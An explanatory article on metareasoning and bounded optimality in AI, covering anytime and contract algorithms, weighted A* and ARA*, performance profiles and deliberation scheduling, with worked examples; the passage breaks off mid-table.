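# Bounded optimality, anytime algorithms and metareasoning: how much should an agent compute?

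## Why an agent must decide how long to think

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations are worth doing. It is studied in artificial intelligence and decision theory, and it concerns any agent (a person, a robot, a piece of software) that has to act in a world that changes while it thinks. Such an agent can't wait until it has worked out the best action, because by then the best action may have changed or the chance to act may have gone. Researchers have developed three main ideas for dealing with this problem. *Anytime algorithms* return an answer whenever they are stopped, and usually a better one the longer they run. The *value of a computation* is the improvement in a decision that an agent can expect from more thinking, minus the loss from taking the time to think. A program has *bounded optimality* if it does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run.

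### Chess against the clock

In tournament chess, a player who runs out of time loses, however good their position. Chess is a finite game, so a program could in principle find the best move by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Such a program is easy to write, but it would lose every game on time. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian remark in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that it might take 10^50 times too long, a figure they give in passing and don't derive. They also mention the fall of the flag, the marker on a chess clock that drops when a player's time runs out. The exhaustive search ignores the flag and would continue long after the game had ended.

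In this theory, the right move is the one with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a win has a utility of 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, a bold move that wins half the time and loses half the time has an expected utility of 0.5. A quieter move that wins 20% of the time, draws 70% and loses 10% has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55, so it is better. Frank Ramsey in 1931, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, formalized this way of choosing. The calculation leaves out the time a player spends working out those percentages. If the quieter move takes so long to find that the player later has to rush, its advantage of 0.05 may well disappear.

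### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four standards to which a designer might hold an agent, and each one picks out a different chess program.

*Perfect rationality* means taking, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what the agent has perceived so far. A perfectly rational chess program would maximize its expected points against its actual opponents, taking the clock into account. It need not be omniscient, since expected utility is based on the agent's own probabilities. But it has to choose without delay, and choosing takes computation. Russell and Subramanian conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

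An agent with *calculative rationality* eventually returns the action that was best when it began to deliberate. A chess program that searches exhaustively meets this standard even if it runs out of time before it moves. Much of early artificial intelligence worked to the same standard. Russell and Subramanian trace it to John McCarthy, who proposed in 1958 that an agent should take any action it believes will achieve its goals. He thought that a young field should first make programs capable in principle and worry about speed later, and Russell and Subramanian think he was probably right about the early years. Following his proposal, researchers designed programs that would find the right answer given unlimited time, then sped them up and added approximations until they were usable. Russell and Subramanian suspect that such designs are poor starting points for agents that must act in time,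 though they admit they have no proof.

The next standard needs a distinction between two kinds of choice, which *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) explains through game playing. At the *object level*, the agent chooses an action in the world, in this case a move on the board. At the *metalevel*, it chooses which computations to run, in this case which future lines of play to explore, and when to stop and move. Older game programs made hardly any metalevel choices. They explored in a fixed order down to a depth limit, pruning some irrelevant branches. Hay and colleagues note that this can waste a lot of effort. Following a forced exchange twenty moves deep does little for the decision if the result was never in doubt, and the same effort might have settled a close choice between two other moves.

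*Metalevel rationality* is the standard of an agent that makes this second choice perfectly. For each decision, it finds the best combination of deliberation and action, taking into account the resources that deliberation uses. If the chess program has a fixed time for each move, the metalevel rational version examines exactly the positions that lead it to the best move it could reach within the limit. Russell and Subramanian observe that this is usually the move a perfectly rational player would make, but only by a kind of accident, because further search might have led the program to abandon it. The weakness of this standard is that choosing which positions to examine also takes computation time, and is often harder than the original chess problem.

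*Bounded optimality* is a standard for programs rather than individual decisions. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best, among all those its machine can run, in the environments it will face. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, about 67 million, so the memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Far fewer of them play legal chess, and among those, one or more must have the best expected score under tournament conditions. Nobody knows what such a program looks like, but we know that it exists and runs on the machine, which we can't say of a perfectly rational player. It will make bad moves, but it is still bounded-optimal because no other program on that machine would have scored better overall.

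### From Simon to Horvitz

Economists studied the problem before computer scientists did. In 1955 Herbert Simon called for replacing the "global rationality" of economic man with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). His best-known proposal, *satisficing*, is to search until an option meets a preset level of quality, the aspiration level, and then stop. Russell and Subramanian credit him with describing how real people and firms behave, but object that he never produced a general method for designing agents. Theorists could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but this changed only the threshold and left the rest of the agent's design fixed.

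The statistician I. J. Good distinguished perfect rationality, which he called type I, from type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." Russell and Subramanian quote this definition from a 1971 paper, but Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, find the distinction in a paper from 1952. They report, as do Hay and colleagues, that Good proposed in 1968 to control a game program's search with this kind of reasoning. Russell and Subramanian read Good as describing one decision at a time, and on that reading type II rationality corresponds to the metalevel standard. They allow that he and Simon may have meant the design of the whole agent, which would bring both men much closer to bounded optimality.

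A separate line of work came from decision analysis, the applied study of business and engineering choices. Howard (1966) asked what a piece of information is worth, using the example of a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The best bid is then 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. If the company learned its exact cost before bidding, its expected profit would rise to 28/96, so it should pay at most 1/96 for that information. Learning the rivals' lowest bid instead would double the expected profit to 54/96. This information is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide, because the company can make far more use of it.

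Two years later, James Matheson applied the same reasoning to calculation. In *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation* (1968), he observed that people usually decide how much analysis to do by intuition and budget. He proposed treating an analysis as a purchase of information about an uncertain quantity, and judging it by how much it improves the resulting decision. In his version of the bidding problem, the company can commission a fuller study of its costs, or a simulation, before it bids. Neither can be worth more than 1/96, the value of the clairvoyant's information, however accurate it is. The later theory of metalevel choice grew out of this idea that a computation has value because it may change what the agent does.

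By the 1980s, the question was pressing for people who built medical software. Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* started from a recent proof that calculating exact probabilities in a large network of connected medical facts is, in the worst case, intractable. A doctor's program might therefore have to recommend something before it had finished calculating. Horvitz divided the value of a computation into two parts. The object-related part is the value of better information about the patient. The inference-related part covers the drawbacks of getting that information, mainly delay, but also, for instance, a physician's inability to follow how the program reached its advice.

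Horvitz's example is a patient in intensive care whose breathing is getting worse. The program must estimate the probability of a condition before it decides on a costly treatment. It can draw random samples, which makes the estimate steadily more precise, or use a simplified model of the patient, which gives a usable estimate sooner but improves less afterwards. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The net value of thinking then rises to a peak and declines, and the program should stop at the peak, even though more computing would make the estimate more precise. In the first situation, sampling has the higher peak. When the patient shows signs of poor oxygen supply, the factor falls faster and the simplified model becomes the better choice. If blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored rule that needs almost no computation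 may be better than both. The curves are qualitative sketches, not based on measurements, but they are enough to show that the best way of thinking about a problem can change with its urgency even when every medical fact stays the same.

Horvitz also used the term "bounded optimality", but in a narrower sense than the one above. He called a system boundedly optimal if it selects, from its available inference methods, the method or sequence of methods with the greatest net value on the problem at hand. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended the idea to an agent's entire program in 1991, and Russell and Subramanian made this version exact.

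The word "anytime" comes from Dean and Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988), which describes a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition places objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and once an object clears the partition, the robot has until the object reaches the end of the belt to classify it and respond. The longer the robot studies the image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but it has less time when the belt runs faster or objects come in clusters. Dean and Boddy remark that a correct answer is useless if it comes too late. They add that the usual guarantee in computer science, that running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, doesn't help a robot with two seconds left. The robot needs a procedure that gives a useful answer in two seconds and a better one in ten.

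### Three ways for time to run out

How long an agent should think depends on how delay hurts it. Russell and Subramanian define three cases.

With a *known deadline*, an action is worth the same at any moment up to a fixed time and worth nothing afterwards. For example, a grant application that closes at midnight earns no extra credit for being submitted at six in the evening, so the applicant loses nothing by thinking for longer, provided they still submit before midnight.

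With a *constant cost per unit of time*, an action loses value steadily as the agent delays, rather than all at once. Russell and Subramanian's examples include keeping a taxi waiting and consulting a lawyer. If an action would be worth *q* when taken immediately, it is worth *q* − *ct* after a delay of *t*, where *c* is the cost per unit of time. They add that this can hold only approximately, and only for a while, because real losses don't grow without limit.

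The remaining case is a *deadline at an uncertain time*, for which the agent has at best a probability distribution. Whether the agent gets a warning then matters a great deal. A diner reading a menu doesn't know when the waiter will arrive, but can order the best dish found so far when he does. Dean and Boddy call the observation that lets an agent foresee an event its *herald*. Their robot observes the herald some time before the event. Russell and Subramanian put the herald at the deadline itself, and an agent that responds immediately is still in time. Their example is a mail-sorting machine that must route each letter before the next one arrives. Without a herald, the agent is like a researcher who keeps polishing a paper while a rival may be about to publish the same result. Russell and Subramanian mention this case but don't analyze it.

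How long an agent should think depends on what limits its time. Suppose two minutes of thought produce an answer worth 6, and six more minutes improve it to 10. With a known deadline of ten minutes, the agent should think for eight. If each minute of thought instead reduces the value by 1, it should stop at two minutes, which nets 4, because stopping at eight nets only 2. Now suppose the only limit is a deadline that comes without warning and is equally likely to fall at any moment in the ten minutes. Stopping after two minutes succeeds 80% of the time, for an expected value of 4.8, while waiting for the better answer succeeds 20% of the time, for an expected value of 2. But an agent that can keep the first answer ready while it works on the better one gets 6 if the deadline comes between the second and eighth minutes and 10 if it comes later. Its expected value is 5.6, so it should keep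 thinking.

Horvitz's patient also fits this scheme, because a factor that falls from one towards zero behaves exactly like the probability that an unannounced deadline has not yet arrived. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman suggest much the same reading in their later paper, where they propose modelling the harm of delaying treatment by the chance that the patient's heart stops in the meantime.

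## Anytime algorithms and their performance profiles

Many standard algorithms have no answer until they finish. For example, a user gets nothing from stopping a program halfway through solving a system of equations by eliminating one variable at a time. An anytime algorithm always has some answer ready. Dean and Boddy also asked that a scheduler be able to suspend and resume it with negligible overhead, and that its answers improve in a well-behaved way with running time.

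Newton's method for square roots is a familiar example of an anytime algorithm. To find √2, you start with a guess of 1 and repeatedly replace the guess *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. The guesses run 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.414216, and the true value is 1.414214 to six places. Anyone who stops early still has a usable number. Dean and Boddy pointed out that numerical analysts already had many such methods, and that programmers could easily recast heuristic search, which most game and route-planning programs use, in the same form.

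Shlomo Zilberstein, a computer scientist who worked on the idea through the 1990s, spelled out what makes an anytime algorithm useful. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, asks for seven properties:

- *Measurable quality*: it is possible to determine exactly how good an approximate answer is, if only afterwards, by comparing it with the correct one.
- *Recognizable quality*: the program can determine this quickly while it is still running.
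- *Monotonicity*: the answer never gets worse with more time or better input.
- *Consistency*: runs of the same length give answers of similar quality, so a designer can predict what a given amount of time will buy.
- *Diminishing returns*: the largest improvements come early.
- *Interruptibility*: the program gives some answer whenever it has to stop.
- *Preemptibility*: another task can take over the processor for a while at little cost.

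Recognizable quality makes monotonicity easy to achieve, because a program that can compare its answers can store the best one and return it even if its latest attempt was worse. Diminishing returns matter for deciding when to stop. If each second of delay lowers utility by the same amount, and the next second of computing wouldn't improve the answer enough to make up for that loss, no later second will either.

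### Measuring a performance profile

A *performance profile* gives the quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. Dean and Boddy measured quality by how useful a robot's response would be, and they described several shapes of profile. A *one-shot* profile stays at zero until the algorithm finishes, then jumps to its final value. Other profiles rise in a straight line, either indefinitely or up to a ceiling. In a profile with diminishing returns, the slope never increases.

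To measure a profile, a designer runs the algorithm on a set of sample problems and records the quality of its answer at regular intervals. Lemons, Ruml and colleagues (2023), in *Rectangle Search*, did this for several planning programs. They defined quality as the cost of the best known solution divided by the cost of the program's current solution. A plan that costs 125 when the best known plan costs 100 scores 0.8, and a program that has found no plan scores 0. They averaged the scores over all the test problems at each moment. They warn that the average can rise either because the program has improved a plan it already had or because it has solved another problem for the first time.

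An average of this kind is an *expected* performance profile. It doesn't show how much quality varies between problems. Suppose that after one second, one route planner has a route of quality 0.9 on half of the sample problems and 0.3 on the other half, while a second planner always has a route of quality 0.6. Both have an expected quality of 0.6 at that moment, but if the robot needs a route of at least 0.5 to get through safely, only the first planner fails, on half of the problems. A *distributional* profile shows this difference because it gives the probability of each level of quality at each time.

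A *conditional* profile also accounts for the algorithm's input. A route planner may depend on a map from the robot's vision software, which is itself an anytime algorithm. With a detailed map, the planner might reach a quality of 0.9 in four seconds, while with a rough one it might level off at 0.7 however long it runs. A designer splitting ten seconds between vision and planning needs the conditional profile, because the expected profile averages over good and bad maps.

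All of these profiles are statistics about past runs, so how well they predict future performance depends on how closely the sample problems resemble the ones the agent will meet.

### Algorithms that need to know their deadline

Some algorithms trade time for quality but need to know the time available before they start. Stuart Russell and Zilberstein called these *contract algorithms* in 1991, to distinguish them from *interruptible* ones. For instance, a search program might choose how many moves to look ahead to fill exactly ten seconds. If someone stops it after nine seconds, it may have no answer, and if the deadline is extended to twenty, it can't use the extra time.

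Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) observe in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that contract algorithms are often more intuitive to design and use simpler data structures, which makes them easier to build and maintain. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* adds that theoretical computer science provides many of them in the form of approximation schemes. The user of such a scheme specifies how close to the optimum the answer has to be, and greater accuracy requires a longer run.

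Russell and Zilberstein found a simple way to make any contract algorithm interruptible. Run it with a contract of 1 unit of time, then start again with 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, always keeping the answer from the longest contract finished so far. When an interruption comes, return that answer. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract finishes, because the time spent on it has then produced nothing:

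| Contract under way | Runs from | Interrupted just before | Longest finished contract | Share of elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | 7 | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| 16 | 15 | 31 | 8 | 26% |
| 32 | 31 | 63 | 16 | 25.4% |

The share falls towards a quarter but never reaches it. The first *n* contracts take 1 + 2 + … + 2^(*n*−1) = 2^*n* − 1 units in total, and the longest of them takes 2^(*n*−1). The next contract finishes at 2^(*n*+1) − 1, so if the interruption comes at a time *t* while it is running, *t* is less than four times 2^(*n*−1). The answer available is therefore always as good as the one the algorithm would have given with a known deadline of more than *t*/4. A machine four times as fast makes up the loss completely, since by time *t* it has finished a contract worth more than *t* units on the original machine. The only exception is an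 interruption before the first contract ends, when there is no answer.

The factor of four comes from time spent on the unfinished contract and on earlier contracts whose answers have been replaced. In the fourth row, the unfinished contract took 16 of the 31 units, and the contracts replaced by the 8-unit contract took 7. Changing the growth rate reduces one kind of waste but increases the other. If each contract is *b* times as long as the one before, the worst-case factor approaches *b*²/(*b* − 1). This is lowest when the contracts double in length, which gives 4. Both *b* = 1.5 and *b* = 3 give 4.5, because slower growth spends more time on contracts that are later replaced and faster growth spends more on the unfinished one.

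In *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved that no irregular sequence can do better than doubling on a single processor. They also considered an agent that has a probability distribution for the deadline and knows the algorithm's performance profile. The best sequence then depends on both, and finding it requires a series of choices under uncertainty. Doubling is the safe choice for an agent that knows neither. Russell and Subramanian used doubling to build whole programs that do well whatever the deadline.

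The penalty shrinks with several processors. Bernstein and colleagues assign the contracts to *m* processors in turn, making each contract (*m* + 1)^(1/*m*) times as long as the last. With two processors, one runs contracts of 1, 3, 9 and so on while the other runs contracts of about 1.7, 5.2, 15.6 and so on. The speed-up needed to compensate is then (*m* + 1)^((*m*+1)/*m*)/*m*, and they proved that no schedule can improve on it. The formula gives 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two, 2.1 for three and 1.4 for ten, and it approaches 1 as processors are added. The comparison is with a contract algorithm that runs on one processor and is given its deadline in advance, so even ten processors together do somewhat worse in the worst case than one processor with a known deadline.

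The same mathematics applies to a robot searching for an object on a long straight road without knowing its distance or direction. The robot can walk a short way in one direction, return, walk further in the other, and keep extending its trips. The best possible guarantee is that it will walk no more than nine times the distance to the object. Nine is 1 + 2 × 4, where the factor of 2 arises because the robot walks out and back on each unsuccessful trip.

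Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot. For example, a search to a fixed depth may finish long before its worst-case time. The model also assumes that each contract starts from scratch, although some algorithms can reuse information from one run to speed up the next. For those algorithms, the factor of four is too pessimistic. The best-developed examples are in route planning.

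### Planning a route with an inflated heuristic

A*, a search method published by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael in 1968, finds the shortest path from a start to a goal on a map of connected states. For each state *s* it has reached, it stores *g*(*s*), the length of the shortest path to *s* found so far, and uses a *heuristic* *h*(*s*) to estimate the remaining distance to the goal. On a road map, the straight-line distance can serve as the heuristic. A* repeatedly takes the state with the lowest value of *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*) and *expands* it, which means checking the state's neighbours and updating their path lengths. If the heuristic never overestimates, A* returns the shortest path. On a large map, it may have to expand millions of states before it returns a path.

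Multiplying the heuristic by a weight *w* greater than 1 usually makes the search much faster. The search then ranks states by *g*(*s*) + *w* × *h*(*s*), which favours states that look close to the goal and puts less emphasis on the cost of reaching them. The resulting plan may not be optimal, but it costs at most *w* times as much as an optimal plan. To see why, let *C* be the cost of an optimal plan. Until the search ends, some state *s* on an optimal path is waiting for expansion, and the search has reached *s* at the lowest possible cost. The heuristic doesn't overestimate the remaining cost from *s*, so *g*(*s*) + *w* × *h*(*s*) is at most *w* × *C*. The search stops only when the goal has the lowest value on the waiting list. No cost remains to be estimated at the goal, so its value is the cost of the plan, which is at most *w* × *C*.

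A* becomes an anytime algorithm if the planner starts with a large weight *w* to get a plan quickly, then repeatedly lowers the weight and searches again until it reaches 1. Suppose a delivery robot's fastest route takes 100 seconds, but the planner isn't given this figure. The search with *w* = 3 finds a 150-second route, so no route can take less than 50 seconds, a third of 150. If the robot has to leave at this point, it has a complete route. Otherwise the planner lowers *w* to 2 and searches again, and the robot can still use the 150-second route if this search is interrupted. If the search finishes, it might find a 120-second route, in which case no route can take less than 60 seconds.

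The second route is only 20% slower than the best, but the weight guarantees only that it takes at most twice as long. In *ARA* (2003), Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun used a tighter bound that the planner can compute as it runs. The planner finds the lowest unweighted value of *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*) among the states that still need expanding, which can't exceed the cost of the best plan unless the current plan is already optimal. If that value is 96 seconds, the 120-second route takes at most 120/96 = 1.25 times as long as the best one. Likhachev and colleagues remark that anytime algorithms can rarely give such bounds. A robot with such a bound can judge whether further planning could shorten the route enough to be worth the wait.

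Their algorithm, Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*), also avoids starting from scratch each time the weight falls. It keeps every cost it has computed and a list of the states whose costs have fallen since it last expanded them. The costs of those states' neighbours may be out of date, so the next search starts with the states on the list and expands other states only if their costs change. ARA* expands no state more than once within a search, and Likhachev and colleagues prove that the bound still holds under this restriction.

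They illustrate the saving on a small grid with weights of 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Three separate searches expand 13, 15 and 20 cells, 48 in all. ARA* expands 13, then 1, then 9, for a total of 23. That is only three more than a single search for the optimal path, and ARA* has a usable path after the first 13.

The pattern held on larger problems. Likhachev and colleagues simulated a robot arm with six joints and more than three billion possible states. An ordinary A* search for the optimal motion ran out of memory, while ARA* found a first plan, with *w* = 3, in about 0.05 seconds. In a simpler setting, the optimal search finished in 5.3 minutes. ARA* reached the same optimum in 5.5 minutes while lowering its weight in steps of 0.02, so producing the intermediate plans added about 4% to the running time. When moving some joints carried a higher penalty than moving others, ARA* reached a bound of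 4.5 in 11.7 seconds, compared with 27.4 minutes for searches restarted from scratch with falling weights and 8.8 minutes for an earlier method, Anytime A*. Anytime A* reached the optimum first when all movements had the same penalty, but its bound improved in large, late jumps, which is of little use to a robot that may have to move at any time.

They also planned for a real outdoor robot, on a map about 90 metres across with over 20 million combinations of position, direction and speed. Computing the optimal plan took 11.2 seconds, while ARA* produced its first plan in 0.56 seconds. Twenty-five seconds after receiving its goal, a robot that waited for the optimal plan was still near the start. With ARA*, the robot had covered much more of the route, and its plan for the rest was optimal by then.

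### Getting a first plan sooner

ARA* relies heavily on its heuristic. If the heuristic makes a dead end look promising, a large weight draws the search into it, and the first plan may take a long time to find. Natarajan, Saleem and colleagues (posted in 2025, but older, with a 2019 copyright line) combine several heuristics in *A-MHA*. One never overestimates and supplies the guarantee. The others may overestimate, but they can guide the search out of places where the first one misleads it. The method was tested on sliding-tile puzzles, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order using a single gap. With 63 tiles, it solved 88% of the puzzles within the time limit, against 71% for ARA*, and found its first solution in about half the time. With 48 tiles, it solved 100% against 75%, but ARA* was slightly quicker to a first solution, 15.1 against 17.5. The exact figures need some caution,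 because the researchers report using 50 puzzles of each size, which would only allow success rates in steps of 2%, yet they give the 88% as 88.24%.

The two *Rectangle Search* algorithms address the same difficulty by changing the order of search. They build on beam search, which advances one depth at a time and keeps only a fixed number of candidates at each. An earlier version, which Lemons, Ruml and colleagues describe in *Triangle Search*, removes this limit. In each round it expands one more state at every depth already visited and one at a new depth. It keeps returning to alternatives near the start, so it can't stay in a single misleading region. On the 24-tile puzzle it had the best average solution quality at nearly all times. Rectangle search, which expands more states at each new depth, was the first to solve every 15-tile and 24-tile instance under all six ways of weighting the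 moves, and its solutions had the lowest total weight from then on.

Triangle search progresses slowly when the heuristic is accurate and the solution is long. Its basic form may expand 5,050 states to reach a depth of 100, while a method that follows a nearly perfect heuristic expands about 100. The slow progress was evident on the pancake problem, where the task is to sort a stack by repeatedly flipping the top part of it. In three of the tested versions, at least one configuration of ARA* had solved every instance before triangle search solved any. Triangle search then produced better solutions, but Lemons and colleagues call the wait a significant downside for someone who wants an anytime algorithm. Letting the search go 500 levels deeper in each round fixed this on the pancake problem, but not in a test where a robot has to clean up scattered dirt.

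Motion planners published in 2026 make the same trade-off between an early answer and a good one. *PATACON* (2026), which runs on a graphics processor and plans robot motions under physical constraints, restarts from scratch after each success and then accepts only a lower-cost path. Its path cost falls in steps, with the largest drops shortly after the first solution, so here at least the measured profile shows the early gains that Zilberstein asked for. In *Anytime Global Tensor Motion Planning* (2026), which planner looks best depends on when they are compared. The paper's own planners rarely return any path within a second, by which time two rivals have often succeeded. Over the full time budget, one version matches the roughly 85% success rate of the rival FCIT. On problems that all the reference planners solved, another version had or matched the lowest average path cost in 17 of 21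 cases, against 12 for the rival AORRTC.

*AOC-CBS* (2026) describes Anytime Focal Search, a planning method for teams of robots that have to avoid each other. It lowers the weight *w* step by step and reuses earlier work, much as ARA* does. Its inventors presented it as the first anytime planner for these teams. Such planners assume that time advances in equal steps and that each robot's plan ends at a single goal, which limits how closely they match a real warehouse.

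### Problems without partial answers or visible quality

Some problems have no useful partial answer. Someone who has tried half the combinations of a safe knows that those don't work, but the safe is still closed. The profile is one-shot, and the doubling schedule wouldn't help, because every contract too short to reach the answer returns nothing. Dean and Boddy thought one-shot procedures were adequate when the time available hardly varies, since a designer can then choose a procedure that fits it. They also work well if a nearly optimal answer takes little time compared with what is usually available. Otherwise, the agent needs a default response for when time runs out.

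Anytime planners have the same weakness until they find their first plan. ARA* limits the wait because its first search expands each state at most once, but on a map with millions of states the wait may still be too long. Some problems also have no solution, and a planner that has found no route after ten seconds usually can't tell whether it needs more time or the goal is unreachable.

Judging the quality of a result is a separate difficulty. When planning routes, an agent can measure the cost of each plan and keep the lowest-cost one, but it may not know how far that plan is from the best possible one. The scores in *Rectangle Search* don't help with this, because Lemons and colleagues computed them using the best solution that any algorithm had found by the end of the experiment, which a program in the middle of a run doesn't have. ARA* avoids the problem only because its heuristic never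 overestimates and so gives a lower bound on the cost of every possible plan.

For a medical diagnosis or a written argument, there may be no quick way to tell which of two answers is better. The program then can't tell which answer to keep, so its answer may get worse with more time. More computation can lead to a worse answer even in simple searches. Lemons and colleagues note that a beam search sometimes returns a worse solution when it keeps more candidates at each depth. A route planner can compare the two plans and keep the better one. A program that can't make the comparison has to rely on its performance profile, which gives the usual quality after a given time but not whether the current run is worse than usual.

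## Dividing thinking time and deciding when to stop

A performance profile describes one algorithm working on one problem. Most agents have several things to think about at once and limited computing power to share among them. The robot beside the conveyor belt may see three objects coming, and time it spends on one image is not available for the other two. Dean and Boddy call dividing up this time *deliberation scheduling*.

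In their version of the problem, the robot has one processor and a list of the events it expects, each at a known time. For each event, it has an anytime algorithm that works out a response. The robot aims to maximize the total value of its responses.

### Working backwards from the last deadline

Suppose objects A, B and C will reach the end of the belt after 4, 6 and 10 seconds. The table shows how much each second of thought about an object adds to the value of the robot's response to it. A fifth second of thought about any object adds nothing.

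| Object | Deadline | 1st second | 2nd second | 3rd second | 4th second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 s | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 6 s | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 10 s | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Dean and Boddy's procedure fills in the schedule from the end. Between 6 and 10 seconds, A and B have left the belt, so C gets all four seconds. Between 4 and 6 seconds, B and C are still on the belt, but more thought about C would add nothing, so B gets both seconds, for gains of 9 and 7. During the first four seconds, all three objects are on the belt, and the largest gains left are 6 from B's third second, 5 from A's first, 3 from B's fourth and 2 from A's second. A therefore gets two seconds, while B and C get four each, and the total value is 7 + 25 + 15 = 47. The order doesn't matter as long as each object gets its time before its deadline, so the robot can work on A until 2 seconds, B until 6 and C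 until 10.

Two simpler rules do worse. If the robot always works on the object with the largest next gain, it spends the first four seconds on B, C, B and B. A goes past before the robot has spent any time on it, and the total is 40. If the robot always works on the object with the nearest deadline, it gives A four seconds, two of which add almost nothing, and the total is 39.

Working backwards helps because the late seconds have the fewest possible uses. Only C can use the last four, so the procedure assigns those first. This shows how much more time C needs before the procedure divides the early seconds, which all three objects can use. The robot that chose the largest gain gave C an early second that A needed, although thinking about C could have waited.

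Dean and Boddy's version assigns time in small slices, and making the slices small enough brings the result as close to the optimum as the designer likes. In *Deliberation scheduling for problem solving in time-constrained environments*, Boddy and Dean (1994) handle profiles made of straight segments and assign a whole stretch of time at once. Schut and Wooldridge go through this version with two events in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* and report that Boddy and Dean proved it optimal. In *A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Lesser (1993) describe another version, which solves a set of equations for each interval between deadlines.

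All of these methods require diminishing returns. Suppose B's algorithm is one-shot, adding nothing for five seconds and then 30 in the sixth. The procedure uses only the next gain, which is zero for B, so it gives the early seconds to A and ends with a total of 23. Spending the first six seconds on B would have given a total of 45. To find such a schedule, the robot must compare combinations of jobs. Dean and Boddy note that a method exists for this, but its running time grows with the number of time steps before the deadlines as well as with the number of events.

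They list eight assumptions behind their analysis and think designers can relax some of them fairly easily. One is that events happen exactly when the robot predicts. Schut and Wooldridge describe how Boddy and Dean later relaxed this assumption by giving each event an earliest time, a latest time and a probability distribution. A second of thought about an object is then worth its usual gain multiplied by the probability that the object hasn't yet arrived.

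The assumption that values add up is harder to drop. It means that a good response to one object neither helps nor hinders the response to another. If the robot has to fit A and B together, its decision about one changes what it should do with the other, and Dean and Boddy say the analysis becomes complicated.

They also assume at first that acting takes no time. If pushing an object off the belt takes one second, the robot has to finish thinking a second earlier. If the only aim is to finish both thinking and acting as soon as possible, the robot should stop thinking when another second of thought would save less than a second of action. Information also goes out of date. If the robot takes its picture early, it has longer to study the picture but has to predict further ahead.

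### The robot courier

In 1989 Boddy and Dean tried the approach on a larger problem. *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* describes a robot that delivers parcels in Manhattan and has to finish its round as quickly as possible. It can plan the order of its stops and the path from each stop to the next. The simulated city is a grid in which each square has a 20% chance of being blocked.

The courier can reach its next stop without a planned path by heading towards it and going around obstacles. On average this took about three times as long as covering the same distance without obstacles. A complete planned path was only about 7% longer than the direct distance. The profile for path planning is a straight line, because each square the courier adds to its path saves about the same time. The profile for ordering the stops flattens out. The ordering algorithm starts with any order and exchanges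 pairs of legs whenever this shortens the round, and it ended within 2% of the shortest round on average.

Whether the courier should stand still and think depends on how quickly it plans. Suppose it crosses a free square in one second, so that a planned path saves about two seconds per square. If planning takes half a second per square, the courier should plan the whole path before it sets off. At three seconds per square, waiting would lose time, but the courier can still plan its later legs while it travels the earlier ones, because its processor would otherwise be idle.

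Boddy and Dean solved three versions of the problem. In the simplest, the order of stops is fixed, and the scheduler works back from the last leg to decide which paths to plan during which journeys. In the second, the courier first improves the order and then plans paths. It has to choose how long to spend on the order before it knows the new legs, so it assumes they will all be the same length. In the third, it plans paths for the first few stops, sets off, and reorders the rest while travelling.

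The schedules are optimal under these assumptions, but Boddy and Dean didn't measure how much sooner a courier finishes with them than with a simple rule. *Solving Time-Dependent Problems* (Boddy, 1991) gives related evidence from three test problems, in which scheduling that took little computation gave an expected utility only slightly below that of a more complete model, which would have taken too long to compute.

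To judge whether improving the order of stops further is worthwhile, the courier needs to know roughly how much longer the current round is than the shortest one. Boddy and Dean estimated the length of the shortest round from the number of stops and the average distance between them. Their estimates were typically off by about 10% for rounds of 10 to 15 stops.

### When one module needs another's answer

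The objects on the belt only compete for time. In many systems, one module also uses another's output. A medical program, for example, has to diagnose a patient before it can choose a therapy. The time it spends on the diagnosis leaves less for planning the therapy but makes that planning more useful.

Suppose the diagnosis reaches a quality of 1 − e^(−2*x*) after *x* minutes. With a perfect diagnosis, the therapy planner would reach 1 − e^(−*y*) after *y* minutes, and a weaker diagnosis lowers this in proportion. The quality of the final recommendation is then

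(1 − e^(−2*x*)) × (1 − e^(−*y*)).

If the program has three minutes, then *x* + *y* = 3. At the best split, a little extra time would improve the quality equally in either module, so 2/(e^(2*x*) − 1) = 1/(e^*y* − 1). The solution is about 1.2 minutes for the diagnosis and 1.8 for the therapy, which gives a quality of 0.759, compared with 0.738 for an equal split. Diagnosis gets less time because it improves faster and so reaches the flat part of its profile sooner.

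The best proportions change with the total time:

| Total time | Diagnosis | Therapy | Quality | Quality with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
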